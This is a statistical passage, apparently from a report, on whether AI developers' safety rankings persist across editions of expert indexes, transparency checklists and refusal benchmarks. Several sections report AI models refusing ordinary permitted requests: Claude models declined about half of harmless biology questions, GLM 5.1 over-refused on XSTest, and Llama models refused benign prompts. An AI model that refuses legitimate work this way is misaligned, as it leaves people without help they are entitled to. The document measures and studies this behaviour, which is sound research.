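| Current Harms | B-, B-, C+, B- | D+, B, C-, C | C+, C+, C, C | 0.86 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+, C, C+, B- | D-, C, C+, C+ | D-, D+, C+, C | 0.95 |
| Existential Safety | D+, D, D, D+ | D-, F, D, D+ | D, D-, D, D | 0.98 |
| Governance & Accountability | C+, A-, B-, B | D+, C-, C+, C | D+, D, C-, C- | 0.90 |
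| Information Sharing | D+, A-, A-, B+ | D-, B, B, B- | D, B, C, B- | 0.62 |

Anthropic had the best letter grade of the three companies, or tied for it, in 23 of the 24 comparisons, so its first place doesn't depend on one unusually strong domain. The other two companies are harder to rank. Google DeepMind had a better grade than OpenAI in three domains in 2024, but in none by 2026.

Risk Assessment is the domain where OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave both companies a B. In summer 2026 both fell to a C+, but the institute put OpenAI ahead because OpenAI tested for a wider range of risks and worked with more varied outside testers. Since both have a C+, the lead must be smaller than 0.4 points.

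The Current Harms domain depends most directly on how models behave. In it, OpenAI ranked third among the three leaders, then first, then third again, and then tied for second. Some of this movement may come from changes the institute made to the domain's tests during that time. Even so, this domain matters most to someone choosing a model, and OpenAI's steady second place overall would have been a poor guide to its rank there.

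Meta similarly rose from sixth to fourth overall in summer 2026 while its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which finished below Meta overall, both got a C- in that domain. A buyer who cared mainly about the models' behaviour would have ranked both companies ahead of Meta.

The correlations in the last column also depend on the leaders. The highest, for Existential Safety, is the least informative because the other five companies all got an F in both editions and so were tied both times. Information Sharing has the lowest correlation, which fits the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where companies' ranks on disclosure changed much more than their ranks in the safety index.

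### Why the scores may exaggerate stability

The last two editions shared 35 indicators and most of their reviewers. This overlap makes them easier to compare, which is why the institute kept the indicators largely the same. But it also means that the panel graded some of the same facts twice. If a company left its whistleblowing policy unchanged, the same reviewers probably read it again and gave it a similar grade. These similar grades are evidence that the policy lasted, but only weak evidence about the company's next model.

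The reviewers also know which company they are grading. Someone who expects Anthropic to be careful may read an unclear passage in its documents generously, and may do so again in the next edition. The published grades cannot rule this out, but the panel has given one company very different grades in different domains. In 2024 xAI came last in Risk Assessment with a score of 0 and first in the transparency domain with 2.23. Reviewers praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety regulation.

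Outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement between editions is noise, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. With those grades, a statistician could estimate how much a company's score would change if a different group of similar experts had graded it. That would give a rough ceiling on reliability and show whether the lower five companies in winter 2025 had any meaningful order.

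Changes in strictness are less of a problem when they affect all companies equally, because an equal shift in scores doesn't change the ranks, whatever its cause. Six of the seven companies graded in both 2025 editions gained points between them, and seven of eight lost points between winter 2025 and summer 2026. The reviewers grade against fixed descriptions, so the whole industry could have improved and then slipped, or the panel could have become more lenient and then stricter.

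### Grades for disclosure

The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and it acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing can look like one that does no testing. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. If some companies are better at writing and publishing documents, their ranks could stay high for years even if their models were no safer.

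The 2026 grades for safety frameworks suggest that the reviewers gave a lot of weight to detailed documentation. They found, as Axios also reported, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and provisions for outside review. Those strengths could justify the higher grade, but they do not clearly make a company safer if it has also weakened its commitments.

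Answering the questionnaire may also help a company's ranking. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta began to answer it and xAI stopped. Of the companies in both editions, only these two changed whether they answered, and they were also the two whose change in rank the institute highlighted. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024, answered in summer 2025, and passed Google DeepMind, which had not yet answered.

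However, answering has little direct effect on the overall score. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights, moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.07 points, less than Meta's gain of 0.22 or xAI's loss of 0.52. The answers could have a larger indirect effect by giving reviewers evidence for other domains, especially on whistleblowing, where Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of policies they had not fully published.

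Other cases don't fit a simple link between answering and rising. Anthropic came first in summer 2025 without answering. In the first edition for which Google DeepMind answered, its overall score rose but its Information Sharing grade fell from B to C. Zhipu, now Z.ai, has answered every time but never finished above fourth.

In 2024 the institute went further and took one grade step, about a third of a point, off the transparency score of any company that did not engage with the questionnaire. The deduction did not change who led that domain, since without it Anthropic would have scored about 1.96 instead of 1.63, still behind xAI and Zhipu. Leaving the whole domain out of the overall ranking would have put Meta ahead of xAI.

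The institute also considered a bonus for smaller companies in 2024, but dropped it for simplicity. It says this didn't affect the ranking, but whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus, which the 2024 report describes in one place as a third of a point and in another as a third of a grade step. Adding a third of a point to the overall score would have lifted Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32, while a third of a grade step would have left it below OpenAI.

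Reviewers also often have little to grade at low-ranked companies. On governance in 2026, some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. A company's grade therefore depends partly on whether a reviewer treats missing evidence as a failure. Z.ai and DeepSeek each fell from D to F in governance between the last two editions. A change in how reviewers treated missing evidence could explain this even if neither company had changed its governance.

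These objections cast more doubt on the order of the lower ranks than on the gap between the top three and the rest. The top three publish more, but the reviewers also credited them with work that the others had barely attempted, including structured tests for dangerous capabilities and partnerships with outside testers. Readers can check the evidence in the grading sheets. The changes at Meta and xAI also show that the panel does not simply repeat its old grades.

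The three leaders' scores, by contrast, moved by no more than 0.07 points between the last two editions. Their practices may have changed that little by the panel's standards, or the reviewers may have stayed close to their earlier judgments. The institute could test this by giving both editions' grading sheets to experts who served on neither panel. If the new experts' scores for the leaders were just as close across the two editions, the original reviewers' memory of their earlier grades could not be the reason.

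## Checklist scores of published documents

A checklist leaves less room for judgment than a panel's letter grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each specific piece of information it has made public, such as the size of the training data.

In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model and its release, such as whether the company tested for risks and published the results by the release date. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and whether its whistleblowing policy is public.

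Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. IBM reported its model's scores on seven kinds of harm, which ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal data to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point for reporting worse scores. A high total means that outsiders can learn a lot about a company and its flagship model, but not that the model behaves safely.

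### How the researchers gather and score the evidence

The researchers have collected their evidence differently each time. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. For the second edition, companies submitted reports on all 100 indicators and could include previously unpublished information (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents.

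Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent to search the websites of those six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information they had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. They did the 2023 search by hand, so some companies probably scored lower that year than their public documents deserved.

Two researchers score each indicator independently and discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or about 11 per company. Even if they had settled these at random, a company's total would typically have been off by only about 1.6 points.

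The companies then see their scores and can reply. This step affects the scores much more than the scorers' disagreements do. In 2025, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by 9.7 points on average. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM scored 95 points in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the results. They publish every company's scored report, so readers can check IBM's points.

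### Six companies in three editions

The table shows the scores of the six companies that appear in every edition, with their ranks among the six in brackets.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 (5) | 75 (1) | 66 (1) |
| Anthropic | 36 (4) | 51 (3) | 46 (2) |
| Google | 40 (3) | 47 (5) | 41 (3) |
| Amazon | 12 (6) | 41 (6) | 39 (4) |
| OpenAI | 48 (2) | 49 (4) | 35 (5) |
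| Meta | 54 (1) | 60 (2) | 31 (6) |

No two editions differ only in the models they cover:

| Editions compared | Sum of d² | Spearman's rho | New flagship models | Change to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 26 | 0.26 | 3 of 6 | Companies submitted the evidence |
| 2024 and 2025 | 26 | 0.26 | 6 of 6 | 91 of 100 indicators new or revised |
| 2023 and 2025 | 58 | −0.66 | 6 of 6 | Both |

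The rho of −0.66 is not statistically significant, since about one in eleven random orders of six companies would give a value at least that low. The data therefore do not show that leaders in disclosure tend to become laggards, but they are evidence against a stable order. By a rough calculation, a rho this low would occur only about once in a hundred tries if the true correlation between the editions were 0.5.

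AI21's climb is not the only reason for the negative value. Rho is still negative when AI21 is excluded (−0.70 for the other five companies) or when Meta is excluded (−0.40).

### Did the companies change, or the index?

The researchers used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each in 2023 and 2024. AI21, Meta and OpenAI also kept the same flagship models (Jurassic-2, Llama 2 and GPT-4). Changes in models or indicators therefore cannot explain why AI21 passed the other two.

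AI21 passed them by publishing more. Roughly half of its 75 points in 2024 came from information it disclosed during the process, including the first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for Jurassic-2. Without those points it would have had about 37, less than any of the other five scored that year. OpenAI had the same opportunity but gained only one point, by changing its disclosure on a single indicator. The public did learn more about AI21's model, but the company raised its score by answering the researchers' questions, which a company can do without changing anything else it does.

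In 2025 the researchers made the test harder. A company could previously get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training. All six companies lost points. AI21, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 9, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29.

The new test may also have suited some companies better than others. For example, OpenAI satisfied five of the seven new indicators on how a company monitors its model after release, while Meta satisfied two. The nine indicators that stayed the same are too few to show how much of Meta's fall came from the new questions, because a single disclosure would change a company's score on them by 11 percentage points.

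Across the whole index, a company's score seems to depend a lot on whether it writes its own report. In 2025 the seven companies that did so averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects the companies' general openness. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require a public release, such as code or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, against 3.5 for the others. This gap is proportionally much smaller, so the chance to volunteer unpublished information probably explains a good part of the gap in overall scores.

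Whether a company wrote its own report cannot explain the reversal among the six companies. In 2025 Anthropic was the only one that did not write its own, and it came second. Meta, which came last, and OpenAI, which came second-to-last, both wrote theirs.

In 2025, each company from second to fifth place was only 2 to 5 points ahead of the next. That is less than the average gain from replying to the researchers, so a company that put less effort into its reply could easily have lost a place or two. AI21's lead is safer because, even without the 19 points it gained by replying, it would have had 47, one more than Anthropic's final score.

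### Information that companies stopped disclosing

The cleanest evidence of a change in a company is information it gave about one flagship model and withheld for the next. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| Developer | Disclosed in the 2024 edition | Disclosed in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Type and number of chips used in training | Type only |
| Meta | Categories of harmful behaviour its model should avoid | Nothing similar for Llama 4 |
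| OpenAI | Which company supplied its computing power | Nothing |
| OpenAI | How it detects and penalizes forbidden uses | Much less detail |
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training | Nothing |
| Amazon | How it labels and replaces versions | Only the stage each model has reached |

Meta also stopped disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created training data, and the stages and objectives of its training. It lost 8 points on inputs, 13 on the model and 8 on use, the three parts of the index. Much of the fall in its score was therefore probably due to Meta disclosing less, even if the new indicators made the fall larger.

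These cases show that a company that discloses information about one model may not disclose it about the next, even at the top of the ranking. AI21 published its training energy and emissions for the first time in 2024, but a year later it gave no such figures for the successor. The cases do not confirm the reversal as a whole, because AI21 withheld several important facts about its new model and still led the six by 20 points. They are also only a selection, so they cannot show which company withdrew the most.

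Some companies have started to explain why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing for instance that details of its computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses for safety frameworks, also publishes its own ratings. Chow (2024) reported the first set in October 2024 in the TIME article *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. SaferAI scored companies out of 5 based on how they tested their models for flaws, identified threats and reduced risks.

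By July 2025 the method had changed. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a review that scored the safety frameworks companies had published that year on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% on one it had put into practice in an exemplary way.

| Developer | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5) | 35% |
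| OpenAI | Weak | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% |
| xAI | Very weak (0 out of 5) | 18% |

Anthropic stayed first and xAI stayed last. Google DeepMind fell from second to fourth, while OpenAI and Meta each moved up one place. The rank correlation (rho) for the five companies is 0.70, and about one in nine random orders would produce a value at least that high. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI were within 4 percentage points of one another in 2025, so Google DeepMind's fall depended on small differences.

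The two reviews used different methods, so it is hard to say whether any company improved. xAI went from zero to 18%, close to Google DeepMind's score, but the second review covered published frameworks, and xAI had one by then. A company can raise its score a lot on such a scale by publishing a document that addresses the criteria.

Anthropic again came first in a later SaferAI assessment, revised in March 2026, with 34%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. That is 17 points above Anthropic's score, so other companies must have done better on a good number of criteria. Weighting the criteria differently could therefore change the order, though the weighting would have to be quite different to move a company from the median to the top.

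The July 2026 safety index has the most recent grades that draw on SaferAI's indicators. On frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI still ranked first and second among the large American developers, but Google DeepMind was back ahead of Meta. The panel, not SaferAI, assigned these grades, so they only roughly continue the series.

Ranks on safety frameworks seem steadier than ranks on transparency, at least for Anthropic. One likely reason is that a framework usually covers several successive models, so a new flagship model doesn't necessarily change the rating.

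### Why leaders in expert rankings do worse on a checklist

Google ranked above OpenAI in the 2025 transparency index but below it in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Anthropic ranked above both in the transparency index, but below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which the institute's experts do not grade.

The two assessments agree much better on the indicators closest to safety. The transparency index has ten indicators on a model's risks and a company's measures against them. The following counts come from the percentages in Wan and colleagues' results.

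| Developer | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Sources of training data (of 12) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 3 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 1 | 35 |
| AI21 Labs | 6 | 11 | 66 |
| Amazon | 5 | 2 | 39 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 41 |
| Meta | 1 | 4 | 31 |

On risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first, with Google well behind them and Meta fourth. The experts rank these four in the same order, but without the tie. Google's total is higher than OpenAI's because Google discloses more about its data, who can access its model and how it releases the model. AI21 leads Anthropic by 20 points, 8 of which are for sources of training data.

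Some of companies' reasons for withholding information about their training data have little to do with how carefully they manage risk. Several are fighting copyright lawsuits over that data, and a detailed list of sources could help the plaintiffs. Many also regard their data and computing power as trade secrets.

A company's customers probably affect its score too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, and so wants to know what went into it. A person using a chatbot at home needs this information less. The checklist is therefore useful to a buyer with legal worries about training data, but someone worried about dangerous capabilities would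 learn more from the ten risk indicators than from the total.

### Does a company's commitment to transparency last?

Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. Their main evidence is how widely the scores differ. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while Mistral and the image-model company Midjourney satisfied none. If lawsuits and competition forced every company into secrecy, IBM could not have done this. But a company's priorities may depend on its customers, in which case it would stay transparent only as long as they wanted it to.

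A commitment of this kind should keep companies in a stable order, but the order of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 was only partly stable. The rank correlation (rho) between their scores in the two years is 0.40, below the one-sided significance threshold of 0.600 for nine companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 were all in the top four in 2024 and took the top three places in 2025. Most of the instability comes from Meta, which fell from third to eighth, and Mistral, which fell from fifth to ninth.

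Mistral's fall from 55 points to 18 partly reflects a difference in method, because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It also switched from an open flagship model, which anyone could download, to a closed one. Excluding Meta and Mistral, rho is 0.79 for the remaining seven companies. This overstates how stable the rankings were, because it leaves out the two companies already known to have fallen furthest. Still, it suggests that most companies' priorities changed little that year and that two companies' priorities changed abruptly.

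The comparison also leaves out companies that stopped taking part. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft submitted one in 2024 but declined in 2025, so it has no second score. If companies tend to drop out when they lose interest in transparency, looking only at those that remain will make commitment to it seem more durable than it is.

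The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the index does not yet show whether AI21 kept its lead for a third time or whether Meta recovered. The next edition may also reflect the EU's AI Act, which requires developers that offer their models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to apply from August 2026. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the official template for the summary and expect scores to rise. Companies that have disclosed the least about their data can raise their scores the most, so their ranks could improve even if they give transparency no higher priority than before.

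## Standard safety benchmarks run on successive flagship models

A benchmark tests models directly, whereas panels and checklists mostly assess what companies publish about themselves. The tester sends every model the same fixed set of prompts and scores the answers. A developer can't raise its score by writing a better policy, but it can train a model on the kinds of prompts that a public benchmark contains.

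Stanford University's HELM project runs two safety benchmarks, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, on models from many developers. The Future of Life Institute includes the scores in the evidence it gives its expert panel, so readers can compare one flagship with the next.

### What the benchmarks ask

HELM Safety averages five tests into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

| Test | What a model has to do |
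|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuse plainly dangerous requests |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Stay harmless when people probe for bad behaviour |
| BBQ | Answer multiple-choice questions without relying on stereotypes |
| XSTest | Refuse unsafe requests but answer safe ones that look unsafe |

On BBQ, an answer gets credit only if it exactly matches the correct option. On the other four tests, two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each answer.

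AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The categories fall into four groups: system and operational risks such as cyberattacks, content risks such as child sexual abuse material, societal risks such as surveillance, and legal risks such as defamation. A model's score is the share of requests it appropriately refuses. Every prompt breaks a rule, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. HELM Safety penalizes over-refusal through only one of its five tests, XSTest.

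AIR-Bench has so many prompts that luck in their selection would typically move a score by only about 0.01. The reliability ceiling is therefore close to 1, and this noise cannot explain large changes in rank.

### AIR-Bench scores for two sets of models

The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed AIR-Bench scores for eight developers in the evidence for its winter 2025 index. Seven of them also have scores in the summer 2026 edition.

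| Developer | Model in winter 2025 | Score | Model in summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.93 | GPT-5.5 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.86 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | Muse Spark | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | GLM 5.1 | 0.94 |
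| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.48 | V4 Pro | 0.78 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0.40 | Grok 4.3 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | – | – | Mistral Large 3 | 0.40 |

For the seven developers with two scores, the rank correlation (rho) is 0.51. This is below the one-sided threshold of 0.714, so the agreement could easily be due to chance. The ordinary correlation between the scores is similar, at 0.47. Since the ceiling is close to 1, this would mean that about half of the real differences between models carried over. But with only seven developers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to rule out much.

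Most of the disagreement comes from Z.ai, which rose from fifth of the seven to first. Rho for the other six is 0.88. Leaving out the company that moved furthest is bound to raise rho, but the order of the rest barely changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud were the top three of those six both times.

Z.ai's rise may be partly due to HELM first testing GLM-4.5-Air, a lighter version of Z.ai's flagship, and then GLM 5.1, a full-sized model. Anthropic's two models also come from different tiers, the middle-tier Sonnet and the higher-tier Opus. The size of the upgrade between models also varies by developer. DeepSeek went from R1 to V4, a new main release, while xAI only went from Grok 4 to Grok 4.3.

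The low scorers improved far more than the high scorers, so the gap between the best and worst of the seven shrank from 0.53 to 0.17. The theory of reputation predicts such catching up when customers get a steady stream of test scores, and some regression to the mean would also be normal. The Future of Life Institute may also have encouraged it by advising Z.ai and DeepSeek in winter 2025 to do better on benchmarks of system and operational risks. Z.ai's score on those benchmarks then rose from 0.29 to 0.94 and DeepSeek's from 0.28 to 0.70. However, xAI's rose from 0.30 to 0.78, and the institute did not mention benchmarks in its published advice to xAI.

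Persistence also varied between the four groups of risks. Rho was 0.63 for societal risks, 0.57 for content risks, 0.46 for legal risks and only 0.23 for system and operational risks, so the earlier ranking would have been little help to a company worried about cyberattacks. In that last group, Anthropic fell from second to sixth of the seven as its score dropped from 0.81 to 0.75 while most others rose.

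### Two tests of the same models

The Future of Life Institute retrieved HELM Safety and AIR-Bench scores for the same eight models on 31 May 2026. It had collected scores on a third benchmark, TrustLLM, two weeks earlier. TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics.

| Developer | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
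|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Z.ai's GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench and sixth on HELM Safety. Rho between these two benchmarks is 0.47, even though both mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. TrustLLM correlates more strongly with each of them, at 0.77, but seven of the eight developers scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on it, so it hardly separates them.

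Switching from AIR-Bench to HELM Safety therefore changed the order of developers about as much as switching from one set of models to the next. If a publisher replaces its benchmark between editions, a rho of about 0.5 could appear even if no developer released a new model. Keeping the same rank on one benchmark is also not the same as keeping the same rank in safety. A developer could stay at the top of AIR-Bench for years by training its models to refuse rule-breaking requests, and still do badly on a test that includes harmless requests.

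Developers' AIR-Bench ranks in winter 2025 agree better with their summer 2026 ranks on HELM Safety (0.74) than on AIR-Bench itself (0.51). With only seven developers, the difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that GLM 5.1's AIR-Bench score was the exception and that Z.ai had not overtaken the other developers in general.

GLM 5.1 may have done well on AIR-Bench partly because it refuses too much. It scored 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight models, and the next lowest scored 0.75. But over-refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests (0.81), where a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Perhaps some of its answers came back blank or cut off and the benchmarks scored them differently, but confirming this would require reading the answers.

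### How a single zero changes the ranking

Google DeepMind and xAI tie for fourth place on HELM Safety with 0.87, but the institute calculated the two averages differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, and the institute left that test out of its average. With the zero included, Google DeepMind's average falls to 0.70 and it drops to seventh.

The zero is almost certainly a technical failure, since BBQ questions have three options and random guessing would get about a third of them right. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that answers in a full sentence instead of the required single letter can lose every point. Leaving out a broken result is reasonable, but the institute counted in full the Mistral model's BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below chance.

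Treating all developers alike gives a different order again. If BBQ is left out for everyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes sixth. GLM 5.1, which had a perfect score on BBQ, drops from sixth to last. Agreement with AIR-Bench also depends heavily on this choice:

| Treatment of BBQ | Google's rank | Z.ai's rank | Rho with AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out for Google only (as published) | Joint 4th | 6th | 0.47 |
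| Counted for everyone | 7th | 5th | 0.64 |
| Left out for everyone | 6th | 8th | 0.24 |

Gemini's AIR-Bench scores are also inconsistent. It scored 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85 on the four groups of risks, but its published average is 0.77. A weighted average cannot be lower than every score in it, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different run.

In winter 2025, every developer's published AIR-Bench average matched the plain mean of its four group scores, apart from rounding. Several of the 2026 averages differ from the plain mean, including Mistral's, which is 0.40 instead of 0.33. Using plain means in both editions raises rho between them from 0.51 to 0.61, because Google moves ahead of xAI and DeepSeek. Part of the apparent instability therefore came from how the averages were calculated.

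### Dangerous biology questions

Refusals of biology questions differ much more between developers than general benchmark scores do. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six models on 47 biology requests that could help someone do harm, each matched with a harmless request on the same topic.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 |
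| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |

All three Claude models behaved alike, as did both Gemini models. This appears to be the clearest developer effect in any of the benchmark data. Anthropic's cautious models also refused around half of the harmless requests. In a separate set of 181 legitimate biology questions, Opus 4.8 refused 33% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini refused none. However, Opus 4.5 answered all 107 tasks in a held-out test of ordinary laboratory research, so it does not avoid biology altogether.

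The table counts a refusal only when the developer's system returned a refusal signal and no text. If Gemini had written a paragraph declining to help, Mahato would have counted that as an answer. The zeros therefore mean only that Google and OpenAI did not block the requests outright, and their models may still have declined to give dangerous instructions.

Mahato also collected all the answers within a few weeks in July and August 2026. Opus 4.5 was an old model by then, but Anthropic could have been running the same filter in front of it as in front of Opus 4.8. If so, the matching results come from testing one filter three times. They would still help a customer choosing a supplier today, but they would not show that Anthropic's refusals lasted from one generation to the next. Mahato says the effect needs to be replicated at other times before anyone treats it as stable.

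When Mahato tested Opus 4.5 on another benchmark of 104 matched pairs, the model refused 92 of the harmful requests (88%) and 31 of the harmless ones (30%). The perfect score on 47 requests therefore depended partly on which requests were used.

The 2026 safety index has figures for eight developers on a set of hazardous questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which experts wrote to measure practical laboratory knowledge:

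| Developer | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42.3 |
| xAI | 43.9 |
| OpenAI | 84.0 |
| Z.ai | 98.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 99.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek | 100.0 |
| Mistral | 100.0 |

It is unclear whether a higher or lower figure in this table is safer. The institute defines the figure as the rate at which models refuse, which would make DeepSeek and Mistral the most cautious. But it averages the figure with others for which lower is better, which would make Anthropic the most cautious. The second reading fits Mahato's results for Claude and Gemini, so the figure is probably the share of questions that a model did not refuse.

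On the more plausible reading of the results, xAI ranks second on virology refusals, just behind Anthropic and far ahead of OpenAI, although the expert panel gave xAI an F for Current Harms. Alibaba Cloud leads HELM Safety but refused almost nothing on virology. A developer can evidently be strict about virology and lax elsewhere, or the reverse.

### Families of open models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, directly examined whether habits persist across a developer's models. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four sets of prompts, collecting more than 7 million answers. Two judge models labelled each answer as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help, which let the researchers measure over-refusal separately from harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer). Downloaded models have no outside filter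 that the developer can change later, so the study avoids the main problem with the biology results.

Across the models, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how well it refused harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.03. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one test and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

To study persistence, Al Hasan and Biswas compared three generations of small models from Meta's Llama family with three from Alibaba's Qwen family. ToxiGen contains statements, some of them hateful, about minority groups, and OR-Bench contains many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

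| Model | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.62% | 0.03% | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 0.05% | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 0.11% | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.24% | 0.02% | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.67% | 0.02% | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.32% | 0.01% | 0.80% | 0.16% |

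They conclude that behaviour is more stable within families than between them. They tested this with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between families with the differences inside each family. On ToxiGen, F = 5.73 (p = 0.07) for over-refusal and F = 3.42 (p = 0.14) for harmful compliance. An F above 1 is consistent with their conclusion, but neither result reaches the usual 5% significance level, and six models are very few for such a test.

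The over-refusal figures support a lasting difference between the two developers. Every Llama model in the table refused more harmless prompts than every Qwen model, on both sets of prompts. With three models from each developer, chance alone would separate the two groups this completely one time in ten.

But Llama's own rate on ToxiGen rose from 6.6% to 17.1% and then fell to 8.6%. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the change from the first of these models to the last, which makes it look small. Size also mattered. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B over-refused only 0.26% of the time on OR-Bench, less than any of the small Qwen models.

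The evidence that rankings persist is even weaker for harmful compliance. The ToxiGen rates are all so close to zero that they had little room to vary. On OR-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 4.30% to 0.16% over three generations, while Llama's rose from 0.00% to 0.46%. Llama was clearly the safer family at the start, but by the end the two were too close to rank.

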